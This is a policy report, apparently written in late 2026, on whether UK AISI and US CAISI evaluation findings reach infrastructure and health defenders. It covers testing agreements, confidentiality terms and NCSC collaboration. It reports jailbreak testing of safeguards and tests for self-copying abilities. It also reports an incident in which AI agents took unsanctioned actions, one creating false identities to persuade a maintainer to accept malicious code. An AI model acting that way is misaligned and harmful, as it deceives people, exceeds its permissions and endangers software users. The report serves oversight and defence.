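# Do AI safety institute findings reach the people who defend infrastructure and public health?

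## The institutes, the defenders and what a test produces

Several governments run institutes that test the most advanced AI models, often called frontier models, for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Two of the earliest are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They often test a model before its developer releases it, which is usually called pre-deployment evaluation.

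The people who would have to respond to an AI-assisted attack or outbreak mostly work outside the institutes, in cyber agencies, health authorities, banks and water companies. These sector defenders care about onward transmission, that is, whether an institute's findings travel beyond the institute and the developer. This is hard to establish from outside because much of the testing happens under confidential terms. If there is no public record that a finding was passed on, outsiders cannot confirm that it was, but someone may still have shared it.

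### The two institutes

UK AISI began testing models in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That description may be out of date, because *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, refers to a department with the same name as the committee. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute has over 100 technical staff and studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. It tests models for skill in hacking, chemistry and biology, and for abilities that might help them escape human control, such as copying themselves to other computers. It also attacks models' safeguards, the training and filters that make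 a model refuse or block dangerous requests, and studies effects on society such as political persuasion.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Commerce Department. It too started as an AI Safety Institute, and became CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. This section calls it CAISI because most of its agreements and assessments predate that change. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says its remit focuses on demonstrable national security risks (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons) and includes assessing foreign models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of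 unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its budget is about an eighth of UK AISI's. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts it at $10 million a year and reports that the centre had no permanent leader. Two anonymous former officials told the AP that the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office.

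Neither institute can make a company hand over a model. UK AISI has no legal power to compel access and relies on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026), and the Commons committee lists the lack of statutory powers among the gaps in British policy. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI said it did not wish to mandate requirements for developers. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, as is the White House's framework for testing frontier models. Officials finalised that framework in August 2026 but had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

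An institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement, because anyone can download, run and modify it. CAISI has assessed several Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. For a closed model, the institute needs access from the developer whose product it is testing, and the developer can attach conditions to what happens after the test.

### Who could use a warning

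Cyber agencies are the obvious recipients of a finding about hacking. In Britain, this is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on cyber defence. The United States divides the work between the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and infrastructure operators, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which also protects the government's most sensitive networks. None of them runs a payment system or a pumping station, but they have a large audience and secret intelligence about attackers. That intelligence lets them judge a test result in a way the institute alone may not be able to. A finding that a model can take over a company network is more urgent if a hostile group is already trying to do the same with a similar model. An agency that believes the warning can rewrite its guidance, tell organisations which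 software flaws to patch first, and look for signs of the new kind of attack. At the start of December 2026, the NCSC issued a general warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which opens with the statement that frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

Biosecurity and public health bodies include the UK Health Security Agency and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, along with the officials who oversee laboratories and the sale of synthetic DNA. Telling them that "models are getting better at biology" is close to useless, because the right response depends on which step has become easier. According to UK AISI's trends report, models could find and retrieve the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid (a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering), though they still struggled to complete the design.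 They also outperformed human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If models help with designing DNA, tighter screening makes sense because a supplier can still catch a suspicious order. Suppliers wouldn't see help with troubleshooting at the bench, so if that is what has improved, the money might be better spent on early outbreak detection and stocks of treatments.

The defenders also include infrastructure operators such as banks, power and water companies, hospitals and telecoms firms. Only they can patch their own machines, cut a control system off from the office network, or rehearse running by hand for a week. They need to know how fast to act, but hardly need to know which model prompted a warning. In April 2026 the British government sent business leaders an open letter about AI cyber threats. A notice from the trade association techUK, *Government issues open letter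 to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), linked the letter to UK AISI's finding that Anthropic's Mythos model was substantially more capable at cyber offence than anything the institute had tested before. Computer Weekly reported that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, urged boards to discuss cyber risk regularly and rehearse their response to an incident, and pointed them to the basic Cyber Essentials certificate and the NCSC's Early Warning service. The finding gave boards a reason to act sooner on advice that was already sound before Mythos existed.

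Operators have a second interest in test results because many are installing AI models themselves. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC judged that the spread of AI through critical national infrastructure "almost certainly" gives adversaries more to attack.

### What comes out of one evaluation

"Sharing the results" can mean several things, because a single evaluation can yield at least five things that are useful to different people. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by UK AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, is a recent example. It covers three OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. The designers of this range, called Zero Energy, worked through the likely threats to the network and put its design through a security review. They planted no deliberate way in, so the models had to find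 their own. The team disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

A run like this produces a raw transcript, a log of the commands the model issued and the replies it got. The institute's researchers need it to check that the score reflects what the model did. The developer can learn from it, and so can specialists at a cyber agency, who might work out what such an attack would look like in a victim's logs. A water company could do very little with it. A transcript of a successful attack is also the riskiest output to circulate, since others may be able to use it as instructions. UK AISI does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks,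 to prevent misuse.

Scores summarize the transcripts as numbers. They can come from capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden string, from written questions, or from comparisons between groups of people. In one UK AISI study, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with a group that had only the internet. Developers can use scores to decide whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it, and officials can use them to compare models. Most defenders need the scores translated first. UK AISI reported in late 2025 that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A hospital's security manager would reasonably ask whether an apprentice could get into the hospital. Results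 from a range are easier for defenders to use because a result such as "took over a reviewed company network twelve times out of twelve" needs little translation.

Developers frequently give models to CAISI with safeguards reduced or removed. This is the right way to measure a model's underlying ability, but it doesn't test how well the safeguards work. To test them, experts attack a protected model and look for a jailbreak, a way of getting it to answer requests it should refuse. UK AISI has found at least one in every system it has tested, but the effort required varies enormously. The expert time needed for certain kinds of malicious request differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. The jailbreak method should go to the developer, who can fix the weakness. Sending it to a thousand banks would mostly increase the chance of a leak. A bank that has built the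 model into its own services has good reason to know that someone has beaten the safeguards and how hard that was, but it doesn't need the method.

A test may also turn up vulnerabilities in real software. Zero Energy shows how this could happen. It had no planted route, so whatever the models exploited was an unintentional weakness. It might be a configuration mistake specific to that range, which matters to nobody else, or a flaw in a product that real companies use. If it is a product flaw, the software's maker has to hear about it before the public does, because early publicity helps attackers. The maker then has to write a patch, and everyone who uses the product has to install it.

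The word "vulnerability" is ambiguous here, because UK AISI also uses it for weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations of frontier models. They most likely mean weaknesses in the models, but a bank's security team might well think they mean flaws in software that it needs to patch.

The last product is a judgement about the trend, based on many evaluations. Examples are UK AISI's estimate that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles roughly every eight months, and the conclusion that models can now attack weakly defended networks without human help. No developer can fix that by adjusting one model, but this is the finding that everyone else can act on. Agencies can change their advice, operators can bring forward work they had planned for next year, and ministers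 can provide funding. It is also the easiest finding to share, since it need not reveal a working attack or a developer's secrets. However, a finding that attackers are getting faster is too vague to help a utility decide which of its systems to fix first.

### Where a finding can go

A finding has five possible routes out of an institute:

- Back to the developer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) states that companies use test findings to strengthen their safeguards. This is the route that the testing arrangements exist to serve, and the only one open to a jailbreak in full detail without much added risk.
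- Across government. The same factsheet lists "national security partners" among the recipients of UK AISI's findings, and says that experts from the NCSC and the defence science agencies work closely with the institute. In the US, officials from other agencies may join CAISI's evaluations, and they give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.
- To allied governments. UK AISI counts sharing findings with allies as part of its mission, and the two institutes have tested models jointly.
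- To operators in confidence, for instance through a closed briefing for banks. The factsheet's list of recipients has AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts on it, and no operators. They may still get findings second-hand from an agency such as the NCSC.
- To the public, including every defender who happens to be reading. The usual vehicle is a public summary, a short account of a test that leaves out most of the results.

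The routes can connect, sometimes quickly. On 29 November 2026 UK AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI might come to advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to a Commons committee (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026), and that afternoon the government published it as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). But the letter gave a judgement about the trend to the one reader best placed to publicise it, so this case is a poor guide to how fast a technical finding reaches a power company.

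Speed matters because abilities that first appear in closed models appear some months later in open-weight models, from which anyone can remove the developer's controls. A commentary from the defence think tank RUSI made a similar point about Mythos, describing it as one of a class of capabilities likely to spread rather than a single model that could be contained. Defenders therefore have only the time between the first test and the release of a comparable open-weight model to prepare.

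## What the testing agreements allow the institutes to pass on

The terms on which an institute gets a model determine whether it can share its findings. If a developer lends an unreleased model on condition that the results stay between the two of them, the institute can't brief a bank about them. Most of those terms are not public. The British government has published three memoranda of understanding with developers, which are short statements of how the two sides intend to cooperate and have little to do with testing. The US government has announced its agreements but apparently not published them. These documents partly show whether other government agencies may see results, but not whether a developer can block publication or what an institute has to do when it discovers a danger to someone else.

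### The British memoranda

Each memorandum is between one company and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Most of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025) concerns public services, supply chains and data on how people use AI. Its one sentence on security work states that DSIT and Anthropic will continue their joint research into the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, through Anthropic's partnership with UK AISI, and will work together to reduce those risks.

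DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July and has a section on exchanging technical information. OpenAI and the government "may" develop a new information-sharing programme with UK AISI, and may work together "to deepen knowledge across government around evolving model capabilities and risks". That phrase is the closest any of the memoranda comes to permitting information to be passed on, since it implies that officials outside UK AISI will learn about the models. But "may" does not commit either party to do this, and deepening knowledge could mean holding a seminar for civil servants as easily as sharing test results.

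The most specific promise on access is in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which dates from December and runs for 36 months. Google DeepMind will give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and exchange more technical information with it, including on emerging security risks and signs that AI progress is accelerating. The company will also explore ways of using AI to find and fix threats to national cyber resilience, but this commitment doesn't mention the results of tests on Google's own models.

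None of the three agreements is legally binding, and none has a confidentiality clause. The closest is a paragraph in the Google DeepMind agreement that requires both sides to obey privacy law and rules out processing personal data without a separate agreement. That paragraph does not restrict who may read a report about a model's hacking skills.

UK AISI is probably not free to share whatever it likes. A company is unlikely to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off unless there are written terms on secrecy. All three memoranda are "without prejudice" to any binding agreements, which leaves room for separate contracts. This wording is standard and doesn't prove that such contracts exist, but the terms on sharing are most likely outside the memoranda.

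UK AISI's announcements suggest that it has more than one kind of agreement with developers. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a research memorandum that builds on its existing testing work with the company and provides for shared data and joint publications. The first topics include monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour and studying AI's effect on the economy. Google DeepMind (2025) also lists research into the social and emotional effects of AI systems. Both sides will write the joint papers for publication, so the plan to produce them is little evidence of how they treat a bad test result.

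### The American agreements

The US arrangements began in August 2024, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing and Evaluation* announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave the institute access to the companies' major new models before and after release. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that a spokesperson had confirmed the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, so CAISI had agreements with five developers. NIST's announcement didn't specify which terms had changed, so the rules on sharing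 results may have become looser, become stricter or stayed the same.

When the U.S. Department of Commerce set out CAISI's tasks in 2025, it told the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that might endanger national security. The May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments. Classified work lets the intelligence agencies use what they know about real attackers in the tests, which should make the results more useful to them. But a classified result can go only to people with security clearance and a reason to see it, and few people at a water company have either. Even with the developer's consent, an official would have to declassify the result or write an unclassified version before anyone else could see it.

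Freedom-of-information requests can sometimes fill gaps like these, but the known ones cover related subjects. A request by the journalist Todd Feathers, titled *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, sought records of NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium, a much larger advisory group. The site where it was posted lists it as completed. In Britain, a request about the OpenAI memorandum asked which problems the government had prioritised and how many projects had got beyond experiments. IT Brief UK, citing the firm Valliance, reported that the response indicated no trials had taken place. Neither request sought the testing terms, so neither shows whether the government involved would release them.

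### The announcement that disappeared

NIST released the announcement on 5 May 2026. By the afternoon of 11 May, its link on the government's website led to the message "Sorry, we cannot find that page", and later to CAISI's general site, Rozen reported for Reuters. The reason was unclear, and neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately replied to Reuters' questions.

Reporters have offered partial explanations. CAISI's staff were told to take the page down but not why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself over who gets to regulate AI*, which doesn't give a source. The Washington Post attributed the removal to feeling within the White House, according to a story reposted by MEXC, which is this report's only source for the Post's account. The same story describes an embarrassing week for the administration, in which Kevin Hassett, director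 of the National Economic Council, suggested testing new models much as the Food and Drug Administration tests drugs. This alarmed the industry, and within hours the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, posted that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. Defense One (2026) relayed a Post report that Commerce officials were resisting a White House proposal to put an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community. An announcement that companies were submitting models to the Commerce Department before release could have been unwelcome because it resembled the approval regime that Wiles was playing down and strengthened Commerce's claim to the work. No official has confirmed either motive in these accounts.

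Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the commerce secretary in August to justify the removal of the documentation and the reported blocking of CAISI's assessment reports. The deleted press release was the main official description of the new agreements' purpose, and a utility or state health department looking for the government's own account would no longer have found it. The removal didn't cancel the agreements, and copies of the text survive.

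### What a testing contract has to settle

Neither the British memoranda nor the American announcements define what counts as confidential. A narrow definition would cover only what the developer supplies, such as the model's parameters, its unreleased features and the design of its safeguards. The institute could then repeat its own observations, such as "this model took over a simulated company network." A broad definition would cover anything learned through access to the model, so that same observation would be the developer's secret.

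NIST has published one example of the terms it uses with outside organisations, the 2023 template for members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium. The template is not a testing agreement, so it can't show what any company agreed to when it handed over a model. The consortium helps to develop guidelines for AI testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic joined it in February 2024, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard type of federal contract. The Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act sets the basic confidentiality rules for these contracts. It prohibits an agency from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial information obtained from its partner. The agency may also protect the results of the joint work from disclosure for up to five years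 if they would have been confidential had the partner supplied them, but the Act does not require it to.

If the testing agreements follow the same pattern, which is unclear, CAISI has to keep a developer's secrets but has some discretion over its own findings. CAISI still uses this type of contract, and in March 2026 it signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for analysing data without revealing it. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that the models, data or test questions may have to stay confidential because of intellectual property, data protection or national security. Institutes therefore need confidentiality as well as developers, because test questions they publish may end up in the next model's training data, which would ruin the test.

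Ownership matters separately from secrecy, because whoever owns a report normally decides who gets a copy. The three British memoranda and NIST's May 2026 announcement contain no terms on who owns transcripts, scores or reports. The research memorandum between UK AISI and Google DeepMind provides for joint publications, which implies some shared control, but it covers research projects, not pre-deployment tests.

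There is better evidence on which other agencies may see results. NIST's announcement lists "a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities" among the agreements' purposes, and an official from another agency who joins a CAISI test sees at least some of the results directly. It is less clear whether that official may share them with colleagues. The British evidence is more general. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that the institute's work on safeguards is partly meant to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks.

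Sharing between the two institutes is better documented. In June 2024 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and passed the results to its American counterpart. Anthropic disclosed this in a statement quoted by MeriTalk, which attributed the transfer to a memorandum of understanding between the institutes. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* had announced that memorandum earlier in the year, promising that the institutes would share information and exchange staff. A wider technology agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government, repeats the commitment to exchange staff and adds joint work on understanding the most advanced models.

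The Claude case shows that a finding from a confidential test can lawfully leave the institute that made it. But the recipient was another testing institute, which wanted the results for much the same purposes. Anthropic's statement doesn't show whether the company had to give permission, or whether the results went as a full report or a page of scores. None of these documents mentions passing results to a bank, a hospital or a power company. Developers made one broader promise in 2023, when seven of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, voluntarily committed at the White House to share information across industry, government and academia to help manage AI risks. That commitment covers what the companies themselves share, and it doesn't release an institute from a promise of secrecy.

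The public texts do not specify whether a developer may review a report before publication or stop it. Companies in research partnerships commonly get an advance copy so that they can spot trade secrets, and such a right would be fairly harmless if it came with a deadline. A veto would be much more serious, because a company may most want to stop the reports that defenders most need.

The institutes' publications show only that the agreements don't ban all publication. For example, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (August 2026) described embarrassing results that UK AISI had documented, naming the models. In 122 test runs over four days in July, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer with a veto over publication would have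 had some reason to use it. Perhaps neither company had one, or perhaps they judged that suppressing the incident would look worse than admitting it. Unpublished reports would be better evidence, but outsiders can't count them.

The same incident is relevant to the hardest case for a contract, in which a test reveals a danger to third parties. In the worst of the July runs, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and UK AISI identified no real-world harm. If it had succeeded, it would have endangered the project's users, who had no part in any agreement between the institute and Anthropic.

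Less dramatic cases are probably more common, such as a model that finds an unknown flaw in a product used by hospitals. For these, a contract needs to settle who warns the product's maker, how soon, and whether the AI developer may delay the warning. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI refer to working together to mitigate risks, and NIST's announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements". That language fits a developer fixing its own model, but it doesn't create a duty to warn anyone else. An institute may well have an internal procedure, or rely on the normal practice of privately telling software makers about flaws, but the published agreements don't require either.

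### The case for secrecy, and for an exception

The institutes have good reason to accept confidentiality, because they can't test a closed model if the developer refuses. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that UK AISI was already getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In September, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to provide its newest model. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The episode shows how quickly access can stop, but not that Anthropic was put off by fear of disclosure, since its reasons were unconfirmed.

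Trade secrets are another reason. Thorough testing may expose how a company trains a model or filters its answers, which is information a rival would pay for. Theft is also a risk. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from RUSI, maps the dangers of giving outsiders access to frontier models. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, which summarises the work, nonetheless recommends that security concerns should not get in the way of safety-critical evaluation. It calls for agreed levels of access, from putting questions to a model up to inspecting its inner workings. The paper is about the risk of letting someone handle a model, which is different from the risk of letting them read a conclusion about it.

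A developer's engineers are also more useful to testers if they can mention an unfixed weakness without worrying that it will turn up in a memo to another department. It also matters which department that is. According to The Next Web, Commerce officials argued in 2026 that putting evaluation inside the intelligence community would drive companies away from voluntary cooperation and lead other countries to see safety testing as a weapon. Commerce was defending its own role, which is a reason to discount the argument somewhat, but a company with foreign customers might reasonably worry about a spy agency holding a list of its model's weaknesses. The Tony Blair Institute similarly warns in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that turning UK AISI into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body.

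An exception for defenders would probably keep most of the benefits of confidentiality. A contract could let the institute tell named agencies what a model can do, how confident the testers are and roughly when comparable models will be widely available. The institute would withhold the model's design, the prompts and the transcripts. A cyber agency could then learn that models can now attack a certain kind of network without learning how to build such a model.

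This exception addresses the worry about trade secrets well, and the worry about theft fairly well, since a two-page warning gives nobody access to a model. It does less about commercial timing, because there are only a handful of leading developers and a warning about "an unreleased model" would soon be linked to one of them, possibly weeks before a launch. Developers might also fear that a warning meant for ten agencies would reach a thousand companies and then the press. To protect candour, the exception could cover only what the institute measures for itself and exclude what the company's engineers volunteer, though this would leave out some useful leads.

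Flaws in other companies' software are the easiest case for an exception, because the AI developer has no trade secret in them. Jailbreak methods should stay with the developer, and some biological findings would need tighter limits than a general exception provides.

There is a little evidence on whether sharing results deters developers. Anthropic publicised the transfer of its Claude results to the American institute in June 2024, and two months later signed its own testing agreement with that institute. This is a single case with a friendly recipient, but it suggests that a developer can accept having its results passed on when it knows in advance who will receive them.

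*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) proposes a similar approach. The two institutes would share some kinds of information with their counterparts abroad, deliberately withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case. The choice would depend on the benefits and risks of sharing each kind, from evaluation standards to pre-deployment test results, and on each country's priorities.

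That supports the idea of an exception for defenders, because it allows some information to be shared while the rest is withheld. Applying the method to a single evaluation would probably mean releasing judgements about trends, withholding working jailbreaks and deciding case by case whether to share detailed scores. But the proposal is designed for sharing with foreign institutes, which want to know how a test worked so that they can run it themselves. A hospital wants to know whether to bring forward a software update, and the information chosen for an institute would tell it a lot about how the test was done but little that it could act on.

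The proposal also does not solve the contract problem. If an institute's agreement requires the developer's consent for every disclosure, the developer makes the final decision, however carefully the institute sorts its findings. The sorting would have to be settled before the test, in a schedule to the agreement that lists what the institute may send, to whom and how soon. Even a week spent negotiating permission to disclose an urgent software flaw could be harmful.

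### Would a British law replace consent?

Parliament could strengthen UK AISI by giving it a legal right to test models. In an earlier response to a Commons committee, the government promised binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The government also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, but the aim was to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role". That plan did not clearly give the institute a power to demand models.

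By July 2026 the government's position was vaguer, with Narayan telling Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of its approach. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) quoted the minister as promising to "legislate wherever necessary", but the measures it described were narrower. The government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns the security of essential services. These included ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

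A week later the government tabled an amendment to that Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it was meant to help ministers understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring. Smith (2026), in a critical opinion piece titled *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the new clause much more broadly. By Smith's account, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused, and a developer would be covered as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company or data centre used its model.

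Even on Smith's reading, the clause looks poorly suited to pre-deployment evaluation. An energy company can't depend on an unreleased model, so the power would be easiest to use after launch, when defenders have already lost part of their warning time. The government also planned secondary legislation and an industry consultation after the amendment, so the new arrangements would not take effect as soon as the Bill passed.

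A month after the amendment, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The government has since rejected the committee's general direction. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that the government opposed a law requiring independent testing of advanced models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Reynolds feared that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026). Pre-release testing in Britain therefore still depends on companies'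 consent, and ministers don't currently intend to change that.

A power to compel testing would solve only part of the problem. Developers would be less able to bargain for secrecy, because the institute would no longer need to offer anything in return for the model. But laws that force companies to hand over information often restrict where it can go next. According to Telecompaper, the October proposals would limit international information-sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. If that limit covered test results, UK AISI could still send them to CAISI, but not to the AI safety institutes of Japan or Singapore.

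Reynolds' worry about access has some basis. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. British testing was voluntary at the time, so we can't tell from these figures how many more delays a testing law would cause, but developers are evidently willing to treat the British market differently from the American one.

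## From the UK institute to the National Cyber Security Centre

Whatever UK AISI has promised developers about outsiders, the NCSC is an obvious partner inside government. In principle, the route through the NCSC has four steps: UK AISI tests a model, officials elsewhere in government see the results, the NCSC turns them into advice, and organisations read the advice and act on it. The first and third steps produce public documents. Outsiders mostly have to infer the second from those documents and can learn very little about the fourth.

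Officials describe this route only in general terms. UK AISI's factsheet lists "national security partners" among the recipients of its findings. The plainest statement is in UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which says the institute tracks the pace of progress to help governments prepare, and then works with "other organisations like NCSC who publish advice to businesses".

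Neither statement specifies which results the NCSC gets, how soon, or in how much detail. The detail matters because the NCSC could learn far more from an attack's logs than from the main conclusion.

### Spring 2026

The best documented case starts on 30 March 2026, when UK AISI and the NCSC published a joint blog post on how defenders could use AI. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a short UK AISI notice, introduced the post as the defensive counterpart to research the institute had recently released, which showed AI agents making rapid progress on realistic attacks.

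Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* summarises the three uses of AI that the post recommended. Defenders could use AI to scan their own systems for flaws and map the routes an attacker might take through them. They could also use it to sort through security alerts, find patterns across different logs and write reports for analysts. Finally, they could automate parts of the response, such as blocking traffic, quarantining suspicious programs and cutting off a user's access.

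Staff from the two organisations evidently worked together on this text, but we can't infer from that what test results they shared while writing it. The advice is about adopting AI tools in general and doesn't depend on any particular test result.

In April, UK AISI published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. This time the institute advised defenders directly, telling them to attend to "cybersecurity basics", meaning regular security updates, strong access controls, careful configuration and thorough logging. It also repeated the March suggestion that they consider using AI themselves.

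On 15 April, ministers sent their open letter to business leaders. techUK's notice of the letter shows that the ministers relied on the institute for the comparison of Mythos with earlier models and for the claim that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, rather than every eight as before. The ministers still recommended that businesses take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones. Besides Cyber Essentials and the Early Warning service, they pointed boards to the government's Cyber Governance Code of Practice.

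The four-month figure is a small clue about how findings move inside government. In February 2026, UK AISI's researchers privately revised their estimate from eight months to 4.7 months. The estimate concerns the length of cyber task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model completes 80% of the time on a fixed computing budget. AISI disclosed the revision in a post that also covers results obtained after the Mythos evaluation, so ministers seem to have used a figure close to the institute's internal one before the institute had explained it in public.

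The match isn't exact, since 4.7 would normally round to five. Someone may have rounded down, or the institute may have recalculated after testing Mythos, which beat the earlier trend by a wide margin. In either case, the simplest explanation is that UK AISI briefed the people drafting the letter. That would be a documented case of a finding reaching business leaders through ministers within weeks, though a single number about a trend is about the easiest kind of finding to pass on.

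### Institute staff beside government defenders

UK AISI's staff worked most closely with defenders in weekly in-person hackathons, held after the release of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, organised them. GC3's *When AI Leaves the Lab* covers a month of this work across nine government organisations. Participants used frontier models to scan public repositories of government services' source code, working closely with specialists from UK AISI and the NCSC.

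GC3 gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. One team passed each repository through six AI stages, each challenging the previous stage's conclusions, and then had a person check every line of the result. Another ran conventional scanners first, then asked models whether an attacker could combine several small flaws into a serious attack.

The participants produced 407 findings. Some were critical weaknesses that could have let an attacker get past a login, read private data or run code remotely. Departments already knew about some of the findings and had other protections in place, but the rest were new to them. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

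One of the flaws was in an old automated workflow in the repository of an important digital service. An outsider could hide code in a comment on a proposed code change, and the workflow would run it. This bypassed the usual protections against unknown contributors and could have let an attacker steal credentials and tamper with the repository.

The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding. The true cost was higher because experts had to check the output, and GC3 warned that agents generate possible findings far faster than people can validate them.

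The hackathons are better evidence than a joint blog post that the institute's findings reach defenders, because GC3 identifies a piece of the institute's research that defenders used. UK AISI had found that many frontier and near-frontier models are about equally good at scanning code when the task is well designed, and the teams' experience was consistent with this. A department can therefore start work with the models it has, without waiting for access to a restricted one like Mythos.

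This example generalises only so far. GC3 doesn't specify how many UK AISI specialists took part, what they did each week, or whether they used results from confidential tests. They may well not have needed those results, since general experience with the models would have been enough for most of this work. The departments were also an easy audience because their code was already public, so they could send it to an AI company with little extra review. A power company would have to think much harder before sending out the code that runs its control systems. GC3 planned a second phase with more departments, more models and some closed-source code, and said that UK AISI and the NCSC would stay involved.

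UK AISI has also tested its own systems this way. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute's engineers ran several models as agents against a copy of its research platform. One model found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other people's data, at a cost of under £150 in model usage. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event, though a more advanced one detected some of it.

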